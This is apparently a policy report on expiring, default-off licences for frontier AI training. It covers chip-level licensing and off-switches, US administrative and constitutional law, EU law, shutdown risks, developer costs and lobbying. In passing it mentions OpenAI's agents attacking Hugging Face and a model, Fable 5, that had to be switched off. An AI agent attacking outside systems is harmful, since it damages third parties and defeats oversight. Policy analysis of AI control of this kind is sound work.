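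Dividing the keys among regulators does less to prevent abuse. A president might withhold licenses from a company that had criticized him, or from a foreign country during a trade dispute. In June 2026 the US government needed Anthropic's cooperation to get Fable 5 switched off, and the company could have sued first. With chip licenses, the machines would stop working within days, before lawyers could finish drafting a lawsuit. If four of the nine regulators answered to the same president, he could block any license, because the other five could not supply the six required signatures.

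CNAS argues that operating licenses need neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors. This is a fair reply to people who fear spying, but whoever issues the licenses could still stop a chip. A statute could limit that power by requiring regulators to keep issuing chip licenses while the developer's legal license was valid, unless they made a written emergency finding that a court could review. Foreign buyers would have no such protection unless their own governments held some of the keys.

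### When the licensing system fails

An AI service that reads scans for a hospital might run in the same data center as a training run. If the licensing system broke down for longer than the chips' reserve lasted, both would stop, even though nobody had decided that either was dangerous.

O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so patient monitors and ordinary office computers would keep working if those chips stopped. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends licenses that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup if the network fails. The table above suggests that a cluster with a six-day reserve could still stop within a week. A reserve also would not help if a flaw in the security blocks themselves stopped chips that had valid licenses, a risk Petrie acknowledges.

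Exempting chips that serve hospitals would create a loophole, because the same chips can train models. Under RAND's approach, the regulator could instead throttle the connections between chips when a license ran out. Frontier training depends on fast communication among thousands of chips, while a small medical model may run on one. Throttling would therefore make the training run impractical but let the hospital's service continue, perhaps more slowly.

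### Telling training from other work

Throttling the connections between chips would separate training from other uses only roughly. O'Gara and colleagues list heavy traffic between chips as a sign of large-scale training, but also of running a finished model across many chips. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to classify because much of the computing goes into letting the model attempt tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers.

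The firmware design avoids the problem by stopping everything, including internal use of an unreleased model. But paying customers would also lose their service, which would add to the pressure on officials to renew. Petrie's 2025 paper suggests that future licenses could permit only particular model weights or approved kinds of work. A developer could then keep serving an older model while its newest one was shut down, but this is only an idea for later research.

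### What exists in December 2026

The licensing designs are still proposals, but methods for checking a chip's location are much further along. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers from the server, and using several servers can narrow the area. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a demonstration on H100 chips. Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips, according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025).

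That report also shows how the legislation narrowed. In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who used to design chips, wanted rules to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsored that month, kept only the tracking requirement. Under the text quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, covered chips would need location verification before export, starting within 180 days of enactment. Regulators could not use the system to turn off a chip found in the wrong country.

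Supporters even present this as a selling point. Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill forbids all three, although the clause it cites only limits what the bill may be read as requiring. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

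In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing.

 

Both quotations appear in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm Foster's account.

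On November 30, shortly before its chief executive was due to testify in Congress about smuggling, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to verify their chips' locations with its Fleet Intelligence tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 processors. But the tool is software that runs on the customer's servers, and World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* notes that it has no remote off-switch.

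Foster plans to return to licensing in 2027. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), his next bill would require licenses to operate advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify its license before connecting. Whether that would be default-off depends on how often the chip has to check. If it checked only at startup, a developer that never restarted its machines could keep training after the license expired.

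## Whether the law lets a permission end through silence

Many American federal licenses stay valid past their expiry date if the holder applied for renewal on time and the agency has not answered. Congress wrote this rule to protect businesses from slow officials. Under a default-off rule, a developer would have to stop if officials were slow, so an AI licensing law of this kind would have to override a protection that agencies and courts have applied for 80 years.

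### Continuation pending review

The protection is in section 558(c) of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives), a 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions. A license for "an activity of a continuing nature" does not expire while a renewal application is undecided, as long as the holder filed a timely and sufficient application that followed the agency's rules.

The Attorney General's 1947 manual on the act explains the reasoning in its chapter *Section 9*. A licensee who applied in good time has done everything he can, so he "should not suffer" because the agency failed to consider his application. An early draft of the act would also have treated an application as granted if the agency neither decided it nor scheduled a hearing within 60 days, but Congress dropped that clause. So if an agency never answers, a licensee who applied in time keeps the old license, but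 a new applicant gets none.

In the earlier example, section 558(c) would let the developer finish its run while the experts were still arguing. The rule keeps the license in force when officials cannot agree, which is when expiry was supposed to help most.

The section's exception for public health, interest or safety applies to revocation, not renewal. It lets an agency withdraw a license without first giving the holder a chance to correct the problem. Officials could use it against a developer training on an expired license, but, as with any halt power, they would first have to decide to act.

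An authority might be able to narrow the rule by defining a "sufficient" application. Its regulations could require recent test results and a list of every running copy of the model. The section would not protect a developer that left these out, and its license would end on the printed date. Frances Kelsey similarly held off thalidomide by declaring the application incomplete. But this works only for omissions that a clerk could spot. If the regulations counted an application as sufficient only when it proved the model safe, a court would probably treat a finding of insufficiency as a decision on the merits, which the agency has to make before the license can end.

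### Indian Point

A license can outlast its expiration date, as one did at the Indian Point nuclear power plant north of New York City. Unit 2's license stated that it "shall expire at midnight September 28, 2013". That August, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told the owner, Entergy, in a letter (*Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit No. 2*, 2013) that the reactor would continue to operate under the same license after that date.

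Entergy applied for renewal in April 2007. Under the NRC's version of the rule, a reactor's application is timely if it arrives at least five years before the license expires, so Entergy beat the deadline by more than a year. The agency could not finish its review because a court had rejected its general findings on the storage of used fuel, and it was not renewing licenses until it replaced those findings. New York State and environmental groups also opposed another 20 years of operation, according to WAMC's *NRC Okays Indian Point Two's Operation With Expired License* (2013).

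NRC staff expected Unit 2 to run for a year or more without a renewed license, and it ran for almost five years. Unit 3's license expired in December 2015, according to Power Magazine, and the reactor ran for nearly three years after that. The NRC (2018) renewed both licenses in September 2018, more than 11 years after Entergy had applied. The dispute was over by then, because Entergy had agreed in January 2017 with the state and the environmental group Riverkeeper to close the reactors by 2024 and 2025. It closed them in 2020 and 2021.

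The reactors were still supervised. Before each one passed its expiry date, Entergy had to carry out the safety commitments in its renewal application, and inspectors checked those for Unit 3, as World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves Indian Point 3 operation* reports. Closing a large power plant because a regulator was late would also have been hard on its customers. The rule arguably worked as Congress intended. But a reactor changes little in five years, whereas a frontier developer could train several generations of models in that time.

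### What Congress would have to write

A maximum term in the statute might not be enough to end a permission. In the Supreme Court case *Pan-Atlantic Steamship Corp. v. Atlantic Coast Line Railroad Co.* (1957), the statute let the Interstate Commerce Commission authorize an urgently needed shipping service without a hearing, but for no more than 180 days in total. Pan-Atlantic received such a permit in May 1955 while it waited for a permanent one. When the 180 days ran out, the commission still had not decided on the permanent permit, but it let the ships keep sailing, and seven railroads sued.

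The Court ruled for the shipping company. The commission had advised that hearings and court review almost always took longer than 180 days, so a strict limit would have stopped even essential services. Three justices dissented, arguing that Congress had set the limit partly to make the commission decide in time, and that the ruling made the limit "meaningless". Pan-Atlantic's temporary service had by then lasted more than two years. The commission had extended about 19% of all its temporary permits in the same way. Similarly, broadcast licenses could last three years at most, but *Committee for Open Media v. Federal Communications Commission* describes how the agency kept them in force until it decided on renewal.

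Unlike the shipping law, an AI law would be newer than the Administrative Procedure Act. But under section 559, also in the National Archives text, a later statute overrides the act only if it does so expressly. The Supreme Court has not required any particular wording, so a judge might accept a clear time limit on its own. A careful drafter would still add a sentence such as "A license ends at the time stated in it, whether or not a renewal application is pending, and section 558(c) of title 5 does not apply." An agency could not add this exclusion by regulation.

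Congress has written automatic expiry into law before. Under section 312(g) of the Communications Act, a radio or television station's license expires, without any official revoking it, if the station broadcasts nothing for 12 months in a row. The Federal Communications Commission declared that the radio station KVEZ had lost its license this way, and the D.C. Circuit (2009), a federal appeals court, upheld the decision. The same clause lets the agency extend or reinstate a license "to promote equity and fairness". In an AI law, an exception that broad would give developers grounds to contest every expiry.

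A permit for one training run might escape section 558(c) without special wording. In *Miami Mds Company v. Federal Communications Commission*, the court refused to extend expired construction permits because building a station is not a continuing activity. Training one model also has a planned end. But the Supreme Court treated even Pan-Atlantic's 180-day permit as covering a continuing activity, and a developer would cite that case. The argument for an exemption would be weakest under the single license for training and deployment that Smith considers. State legislatures should also check their own procedural laws for a similar rule, since Congress modeled the federal rule on a 1943 Ohio statute.

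### Due process and property

The Constitution bars the government from taking away property without fair procedures, and a license can count as property. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that model licensing could survive court challenges under this and other constitutional limits if Congress drafts the law carefully. Mark was a research fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Scher works at MIRI, which favors a halt to AI development.

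The most useful precedent Mark and Scher discuss for a lapse is *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972). A Wisconsin state university had hired David Roth to teach for one year and did not renew his contract, giving him no reasons and no hearing. The Supreme Court held that it owed him neither, because his contract gave him no claim to a job after that year. By contrast, Georgia had to offer a hearing before suspending driver's licenses because those licenses were still in force. Mark and Scher therefore suggest that letting AI licenses lapse would spare the government an indefinite obligation to their holders.

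Routine renewal could weaken this defense. *Perry v. Sindermann*, decided the same day as *Roth*, involved a Texas teacher whose college had renewed his contract for several years. The Court said he should have a chance to prove that the college's policies and practices amounted to tenure. A developer whose license had been renewed 12 times without difficulty could make a similar argument. A statute can reduce this risk by stating that no number of renewals creates a right to another.

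Developers could also claim compensation under the Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Mark and Scher warn that money already invested in a model could support such a claim, but they leave the analysis to others. When a regulation reduces the value of property without seizing it, courts usually weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. A developer that began training under a 90-day license would struggle to argue that it expected more than 90 days, and it would still own its chips and the stored weights.

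A company that had spent a billion dollars on a run before Congress passed the law would have a better claim. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about trade secrets in pesticide applications. Monsanto had no claim over the disclosure of data it submitted when the law already allowed disclosure, but it might be owed money for data it had submitted under an earlier promise of secrecy. The Court has since read that case narrowly, so developers could dispute how far it applies to training. Congress could avoid much of the problem by giving runs already under way a first license long enough to finish. But those runs would include the most advanced models in existence, and silence would not halt any of them until that license expired.

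### Asking a court to keep a license alive

A developer can ask a judge to suspend a halt order, but when a license lapses through silence, there is no order to suspend. The developer could sue the authority for unreasonable delay, but the court would usually only order the authority to decide, and the authority might then refuse the license. The Court also noted in *Pan-Atlantic* that judges cannot issue shipping permits themselves.

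But another part of the Administrative Procedure Act, section 705, lets a court "preserve status or rights" while it reviews an agency's action. A developer would argue that this includes keeping its old license in force. The authority would reply that the license had already expired, leaving nothing to preserve. If the judge sided with the developer, training could continue for months during the case, as it would under continuation pending review. Idle chips cost money every day, so the judge would feel some urgency. In the DigiCert case, getting a court order to block a revocation took only about 20 hours.

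Congress could bar courts from extending a license and order them to hear these cases within, say, ten days. The halt would then stay in place during a lawsuit, but a developer with a good case would be idle until the ruling. Congress would probably have to keep some route open for constitutional claims, such as a complaint that the authority was punishing a company for its politics.

### Whether training is speech

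The free speech objection is the most serious for a default-off rule because it concerns what happens when the government does not respond. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore theater owner had shown a film without submitting it to the state censors. The state admitted that the censors would have approved it. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction anyway, because the process could keep a lawful film off the screen for too long. The Court required censors to approve a film within a short, fixed period or go to court to stop it, and to prove that the film was not protected speech.

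A default-off license fails on both points, because the developer has to prove its case and the activity stays unlawful if the authority does nothing. If *Freedman* applied in full, Congress would have to require the authority to renew each license or sue within a few weeks. That would restore much of the burden that a halt power places on the authority.

Courts have relaxed the rule outside film censorship. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), on licenses for sexually oriented businesses, the lead opinion still required a prompt decision but did not require the city to go to court. *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) concerned the permits Chicago required for park events of more than 50 people. The Court held that the *Freedman* procedures do not apply to a permit system that applies regardless of what people intend to say. Officials still need clear standards so that a judge can check their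 decisions.

An AI license is probably closer to a park permit if it depends on the amount of computation and on safeguards such as isolation from the internet, because these criteria are the same whatever the model writes. Tests of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon are harder to defend, because the result depends on the content of its answers. Mark and Scher think a court might then apply strict scrutiny, under which the government needs a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. They point out that in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving legal training to terrorist groups without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. They expect judges to accept the danger of biological weapons more readily than that of losing control of AI, so a license aimed at a fast takeoff could be harder to defend.

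This matters only if training is speech. Mark and Scher argue that model weights probably have no protection. Engineers read and discuss training algorithms, they say, but nobody communicates an idea by reciting trillions of numbers. They compare an AI system to a skyscraper, whose architect may be expressing something while the elevator shafts are purely functional. On this view, a training license restricts how a machine is operated, but researchers can still publish their methods. The law professor Peter Salib argues that even the text a finished model produces is not protected speech.

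Others would answer that a rule against making a tool for speech is also a rule against speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, stresses that listeners have a right to receive foreign propaganda even when the people who wrote it have no constitutional rights. Londoño adds a practical argument that officials have more reason to retaliate against a product that people use to express themselves. However, the Minnesota tax applied only to the press, while a computation threshold would apply equally to a model that designs proteins.

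The Supreme Court has not decided whether training an AI model is speech. A drafter who wants the law to survive either answer could require a decision on every complete application within 30 days. To keep the rule default-off, a missed deadline would have to bring a penalty for the authority and leave the halt in place. *Agency Delay* (Hickey 2018), a Congressional Research Service report, describes statutory deadlines and penalties as ways to hurry agencies that are slow to write rules, and Congress could use the same tools here. A court might still find that the government cannot keep speech unlawful by missing a deadline. The default-off rule would then fail for whatever the court considered speech.

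### European law

Courts in the European Union would judge an expiring AI license largely by the principles of legal certainty and legitimate expectations. Legal certainty requires rules to be clear enough that people can foresee their consequences. A license with a printed end date meets this requirement well, probably better than a power to order a halt at any time. A developer could claim a legitimate expectation of renewal only if officials had given it precise and unconditional assurances, and a history of renewals would not usually be enough.

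Proportionality is the harder test. A restriction has to suit its purpose and go no further than necessary, and its burden must not be excessive compared with the benefit. A developer would say that inspections and a power to order a halt are milder and would be enough. The authority could answer that an order might come too late. The EU's courts have let authorities act before a danger is proven, as they did over mad cow disease in the 1990s. They overturn legislation as disproportionate only if it is manifestly inappropriate.

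A halt caused by the authority's own delay would be the hardest to justify. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to have EU institutions handle their affairs within a reasonable time. EU pesticide law follows the same idea as section 558(c). If an approval is about to expire and the applicant is not to blame for the delay, the European Commission must postpone the expiry date.

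The EU's approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to end in December 2022. The EU's food safety authority had not finished its review, and the member states did not reach the required majority for or against an extension, so the Commission extended the approval by a year. In 2023 the states deadlocked again, and the Commission renewed the approval for ten years. The scientific reviewers had by then found no critical area of concern, so the renewal may well have been right, but deadlock led to approval both times. An EU law on AI would need its own rule on late decisions, and its drafters would have to explain why the danger justified treating developers more harshly than pesticide makers.

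### When the licensing office closes

Unless a license stays in force while its renewal is under review, it can lapse because nobody is at work to renew it. Much of the US government shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025, because Congress had not passed a budget. The shutdown lasted 43 days, the longest until then.

Federal law forbids most federal employees to work during a government shutdown except in emergencies involving human life or property. The effect on a company's application depended on whether the agency's silence blocked it or let it proceed. The Food and Drug Administration could not accept new drug applications that required a fee for the new budget year, so those companies had to wait. Share offerings can take effect automatically 20 days after a company files, and some companies went public that way while most of the staff who would have reviewed their documents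 were off work.

Suppose ten AI developers had held 90-day licenses with evenly spaced expiry dates, and the office that renewed them had closed for those 43 days. Four or five licenses would have expired, or all ten if the terms had been 30 days. The affected developers would have had to stop because of a dispute over health insurance, and each would have had an urgent reason to lobby Congress to end it. The president might also have had some say over which officials counted as emergency staff, and therefore over which developers could get a renewal.

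A government shutdown is also dangerous under a halt power, though less visibly, because training would continue while the officials who might notice a problem were on leave. Someone who mainly fears a fast takeoff would rather training stopped during those weeks.

### Separate funding, staggered dates and a grace period

Congress could fund the licensing office outside the annual budget. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. Separate funding would not delay a halt, though Congress would lose some control over the agency. This funding would not help if vacancies left the agency with too few members to vote. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had that problem for about six months in 2017 and could not approve major gas pipelines. Letting senior staff grant one short renewal when a board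 cannot meet would solve the problem, but the renewal would also delay a halt.

Staggered expiry dates prevent a short shutdown from stopping the whole industry. If all ten licenses expired on the same day, a 43-day shutdown would have a 48% chance of stopping every developer and would otherwise stop none. With evenly spaced dates, it would stop four or five. The average wait for any one license to expire is 45 days either way. But if the danger is a technique that every developer uses, the halt is complete only when the last license expires, which takes about 86 days on average with staggered dates and 45 with a shared date.

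A grace period keeps a license valid for a few days after its expiry date, whether or not officials have acted. The table assumes ten developers with evenly spaced 90-day terms and an authority that never renews a license it should have let lapse. The last column shows how many developers would have to stop during a 43-day closure.

| Grace period | Average wait from danger to halt | Chance of a halt within 60 days | Developers stopped |
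|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 days | 67% | 4.8 |
| 14 days | 59 days | 51% | 3.2 |
| 30 days | 75 days | 33% | 1.4 |
| 43 days | 88 days | 19% | 0 |

A grace period long enough to outlast the 2025 shutdown would nearly double the average wait. Drafters could instead shorten the term by the length of the grace period. A 76-day license with 14 days of grace would still end by day 90 and have an average wait of 52 days, but the authority would have to do about a fifth more reviews.

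Congress could also limit the grace period to days when the office is closed for lack of money. The average wait would then stay at 45 days in normal times and be longer only for a danger that arose around a shutdown. The law would need to cap the grace period, perhaps at 14 days, because otherwise a long budget dispute would keep every license in force. It should also keep the staff who can order an emergency halt working throughout the grace period, since nothing else would stop a training run then.

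## What it costs developers, and how they resist

Frontier developers sign computing contracts that last ten years or more, but a default-off permission might let them train for only 90 days at a time. Anthropic had to disclose what it owes when it prepared to go public in the fall of 2026, and its figures indicate how costly that mismatch could be.

### Long contracts and short licenses

By November 10 Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It owes $70.7 billion of that in the year to September 30, 2027, and some payments continue until 2045. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), which used a slightly earlier version of the company's filing,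 reports that it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

About $213.8 billion of these commitments is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approvals, and from March Anthropic can leave an agreement with SpaceX with 90 days' notice. The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are much stricter. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote in a draft quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled*.

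A lapse in authorization could idle roughly $130 million of Anthropic's computing a day. The company spent about $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion of it went to training, research and internal use. The daily figure assumes that Anthropic divides next year's $70.7 billion of computing in the same way and that a lapse would stop all three activities. At that rate, a 30-day halt would waste nearly $4 billion, more than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter.

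A short halt would probably cost less than this. Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it can supply, so it could use idle training chips to serve them. A startup with no released product would have no customers to serve. A long halt would be worse for everyone, particularly if foreign competitors kept releasing better models. In thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. A license designed to prevent a fast takeoff would interrupt that plan.

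Investors would also have to consider how many renewals lie ahead. The Amazon contract runs until April 2036, which is about 38 terms of 90 days. If each renewal had a 99% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of completing the contract without a lapse would be 68%. With a 95% chance per renewal, it would be 14%. Most of those lapses might be brief, but a lender can't know that in advance and would charge more for the risk.

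Developers could respond by renting computing for shorter periods, but Anthropic says short-term capacity currently costs much more than long contracts. It bought $5 billion of short-term capacity when demand exceeded what it had under contract. A law could instead excuse developers from paying for computing that a lapse in authorization prevented them from using. The data center's owner would then bear the loss and would presumably raise its prices.

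### The wind tax credit

The best-measured American example of investment under a repeated deadline is the tax credit for wind power. Congress created it in 1992 with an expiry date. A wind farm that entered service before that date received the credit for every kilowatt-hour it generated in its first ten years. One that entered service later received nothing unless Congress extended the credit.

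Congress let the wind production tax credit expire three times between 1999 and 2004, and restored it retroactively some months later each time. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Wind energy tax credit set to expire at the end of 2012* (2012), developers rushed to finish projects in the 12 months before each deadline, and construction fell sharply the year after. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Production Tax Credit for Renewable Energy* (2008), last updated in 2015, puts the falls at between 76 and 93%. The group campaigns for renewable energy and wanted a long extension, but figures for 2013 from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum agree with the upper end of its range. The industry added 1,087 megawatts that year, 8% of what it had added in 2012.

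Congress had renewed the credit two days after it expired at the end of 2012. Planning a wind farm can take two years, so developers who had expected the credit to end had no projects ready when it came back. The energy research group RMI also attributes the fall to developers anticipating a change in policy. An AI authority that renewed every license at the last minute could have the same effect, because developers would already have canceled orders for chips and data centers.

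Part of the 92% fall occurred because developers had brought projects forward into 2012, a record year. The average across 2012 and 2013 was about 7,000 megawatts a year. Factors other than the deadlines also affected construction. The Energy Information Administration blames the 2010 slump on the financial crisis, cheap natural gas and a shortage of investors who owed enough tax to use the credit.

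A developer with an AI license would have a similar reason to hurry. On day 60 of a 90-day term, it might rent more chips to finish a run before the license expired, and spend less time examining odd test results. An authority could reduce that temptation by limiting the amount of computation the license allows as well as the number of days.

Short AI licenses would probably deter investment more than the wind credit's deadlines did. A wind farm may still be profitable without the credit, but training without a license would be illegal. Wind farms that met the deadline also kept the credit for ten years, so its expiry never threatened a project that was already running, whereas a lapsed AI license would stop work in progress.

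But wind developers had thin margins and depended on the tax credit, whereas AI companies expect profits large enough that they might wait out a lapse. AI companies could also improve their chances of renewal by passing the required tests, while wind developers could do nothing about a quarrel in Congress. And although the wind slump defeated the purpose of the credit, some people who want expiring AI licenses would welcome less investment in data centers.

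### Bargaining when the default is "stop"

Expiry also changes what an authority can demand from a developer. The usual analysis comes from a 1978 article by Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal on how the outcome of a failed vote affects what voters will accept. Suppose a school board proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. The typical voter wants to spend $10 million and dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. If rejection sets the budget at $6 million, she will accept anything up to $14 million. If rejection sets it at $2 million, she will accept up to $18 million. The board can get a larger budget approved when the alternative is worse for her, even though her preferences haven't changed.

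If a developer and the authority can't agree on the terms of an AI renewal, training either continues or halts. In an invented example, the authority wants 20 days of safety testing in each 90-day term, and the developer loses $30 million for each day of testing because its chips sit idle, a total of $600 million. If training halted for the whole term, the developer could rent out most of its chips and lose $10 million a day, a total of $900 million.

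Under a halt power, training continues if the talks fail. Suppose the authority has a one in ten chance of obtaining an order that lasts the full term. The developer's expected loss from refusing is then $90 million, so it will accept at most three days of testing. If its license has expired, refusing costs it the full $900 million, so it would accept up to 30 days, and the authority can get the 20 it wants.

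That assumes the authority makes the final offer. If the developer makes it, by filing an application shortly before the deadline, the result depends on how much the authority dislikes a halt. Suppose officials value testing in proportion to the number of days, up to 20, and consider a halt about as good as a license with eight days of testing. The developer can then offer eight days and expect them to sign.

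| Who makes the final offer | Testing under a halt power | Testing when the license has expired |
|---|---|---|
| The authority | 3 days | 20 days |
| The developer | About 1 day | 8 days |

The authority does better under expiry in both rows, but by much less when the developer controls the offer. It gains nothing from expiry if officials would rather allow untested training than accept a halt, perhaps because the armed forces use the developer's models. The developer can then offer no testing, and the authority will renew anyway. A statute can help by publishing minimum tests in advance that officials cannot waive, so that the developer cannot offer less.

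Developers would lobby harder under default-off permission than under the halt power because they would save more by getting tests waived. Twenty days of testing cost $600 million a term, so a lobbying effort with a one in ten chance of getting the tests waived for one term is worth up to $60 million to the developer. The developer can try again about four times a year. Under the halt power, testing costs at most $90 million, so the same effort is worth at most $9 million.

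This developer would gain more by lobbying to change the law than by lobbying for a renewal. Replacing the expiring license with a power to halt development would save it at least $510 million a term, or about $10 billion over five years. Even a one in ten chance of saving $10 billion is worth about $1 billion, far more than any AI group spent on the 2026 elections. Drafters should therefore expect developers to spend more on repealing the statute than on any single renewal.

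### What developers have asked for

OpenAI's public position has changed several times. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency that could license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke those licenses. This system would have been default-off for new developers and default-on once they had a license, unless the licenses expired. Two years later he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

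On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law that falls between those positions. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews its provisions. Before releasing their most capable models, developers would have to submit them for testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Under the silence test this is default-on after a wait, much like the rule for new chemicals before 2016. Khan points out that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every new model.

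The blueprint also says that democratic processes, not any single company, should decide the pace of AI innovation. That is hard to reconcile with an evaluation that cannot delay anything past its deadline. On September 9, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. That month it also argued that some training runs should need a safety case before they continue. Mandatory rules that require only tests and reports can still let development continue by default.

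In June, eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic went further and proposed a testing regime modeled on aviation. Khan describes it as letting the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail. Because this relies on a decision that a model has failed, it is closer to a halt power than to an expiring permission. Anthropic's October draft requires a judge for each halt, which suggests that the company wants to limit that power. As thezvi reads its share filing, Anthropic also rules out slowing down alone because it wants the whole industry to slow down together.

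It is hard to know how much of this is conviction. In 2023 OpenAI led the industry, and a licensing agency could have slowed its imitators. By 2025 the administration was hostile to AI regulation and Chinese models had become much stronger, which gave any American developer a reason to argue for speed. After the incidents of July 2026, OpenAI had reason to want rules both because it had seen the danger and because it had to repair its reputation. None of the positions it has taken since 2023 would stop a training run just because nobody had reauthorized it.

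### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on both sides of the debate over regulation in the 2026 congressional elections. The best-funded group, Leading the Future, wants a single national framework and opposes separate state rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that the group received $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, which favors more government oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

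The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported in February that the super PAC, Leading the Future, planned to run advertisements about the economy and immigration, sometimes without mentioning AI at all. Voters who saw them might not have known what the sponsor wanted. Meta put $65 million into two groups for state elections.

Only part of this money went toward candidates' races. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* cites a CNBC count of federal filings up to October 20, which found that Leading the Future's network had spent about $34 million on federal races and groups that want stronger safeguards had spent $39 million. Supporters of regulation had therefore slightly outspent its opponents by then.

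Their most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written AI safety rules, was running. Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent $8.3 million against him, and a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million for him. He lost 39% to 35%. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost in November, including a South Carolina senator it had supported with over $2 million. Most of its money had gone to candidates who were expected to win anyway.

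Campaign money may still be useful to developers despite these results. A legislator who watched the Bores race may prefer to avoid the subject, and lobbying a handful of officials over one renewal is very different from persuading voters. The money on the other side also wasn't spent on default-off licensing. A candidate could take help from Anthropic's allies and support nothing stricter than audits and incident reports.

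### Objections and replies

In response to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families, while many of the worst dangers remain speculative. The argument also applies to expiring licenses, since every month of halted training delays those benefits. Peltzman made a similar complaint about drugs that never reached the market after 1962. Patients who would have benefited from a delayed treatment rarely know what they have lost.

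Supporters can reply that existing models stay in use when a training license lapses, so people only go without improvements for a while. The opinion piece in Common Dreams adds that licensing made the pharmaceutical, aviation and nuclear industries safer without destroying them. Nuclear power is a weak example, because American utilities ordered almost no new reactors for about three decades after the 1970s, though high costs and weak demand contributed heavily to that.

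Much of this disagreement is about probability. Suppose a one-month halt loses a twelfth of a year's benefits from AI, and a catastrophe would do as much harm as losing a hundred years of benefits. The halt is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 1,200. Someone who thinks the danger is real will find that easy to believe, but nobody has data that would persuade a skeptic. Repeated halts over paperwork would lose more of these benefits without improving safety.

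Another complaint is that licensing protects the companies that already have licenses. Londoño expects approval of AI models to lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Khan, who is more sympathetic to regulation, calls the tests in OpenAI's blueprint a "tollbooth" for startups when they reach the frontier. The market is already concentrated. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns a stake in Anthropic, estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together receive 86% of what businesses spend on language model APIs.

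Late renewals could hurt startups more than application fees would. As supporters usually point out, a high computation threshold exempts small companies, and any company that can afford a frontier run can afford to apply. But if a renewal is late, Anthropic can move its chips to paying customers, while a startup with one unfinished model may run out of money. Free government testing and a guaranteed place in the queue for new applicants would help. Expiring licenses are also fairer to newcomers than one-time approvals, because established developers have to keep meeting the current standard instead of relying on an approval they got when the rules were easier.

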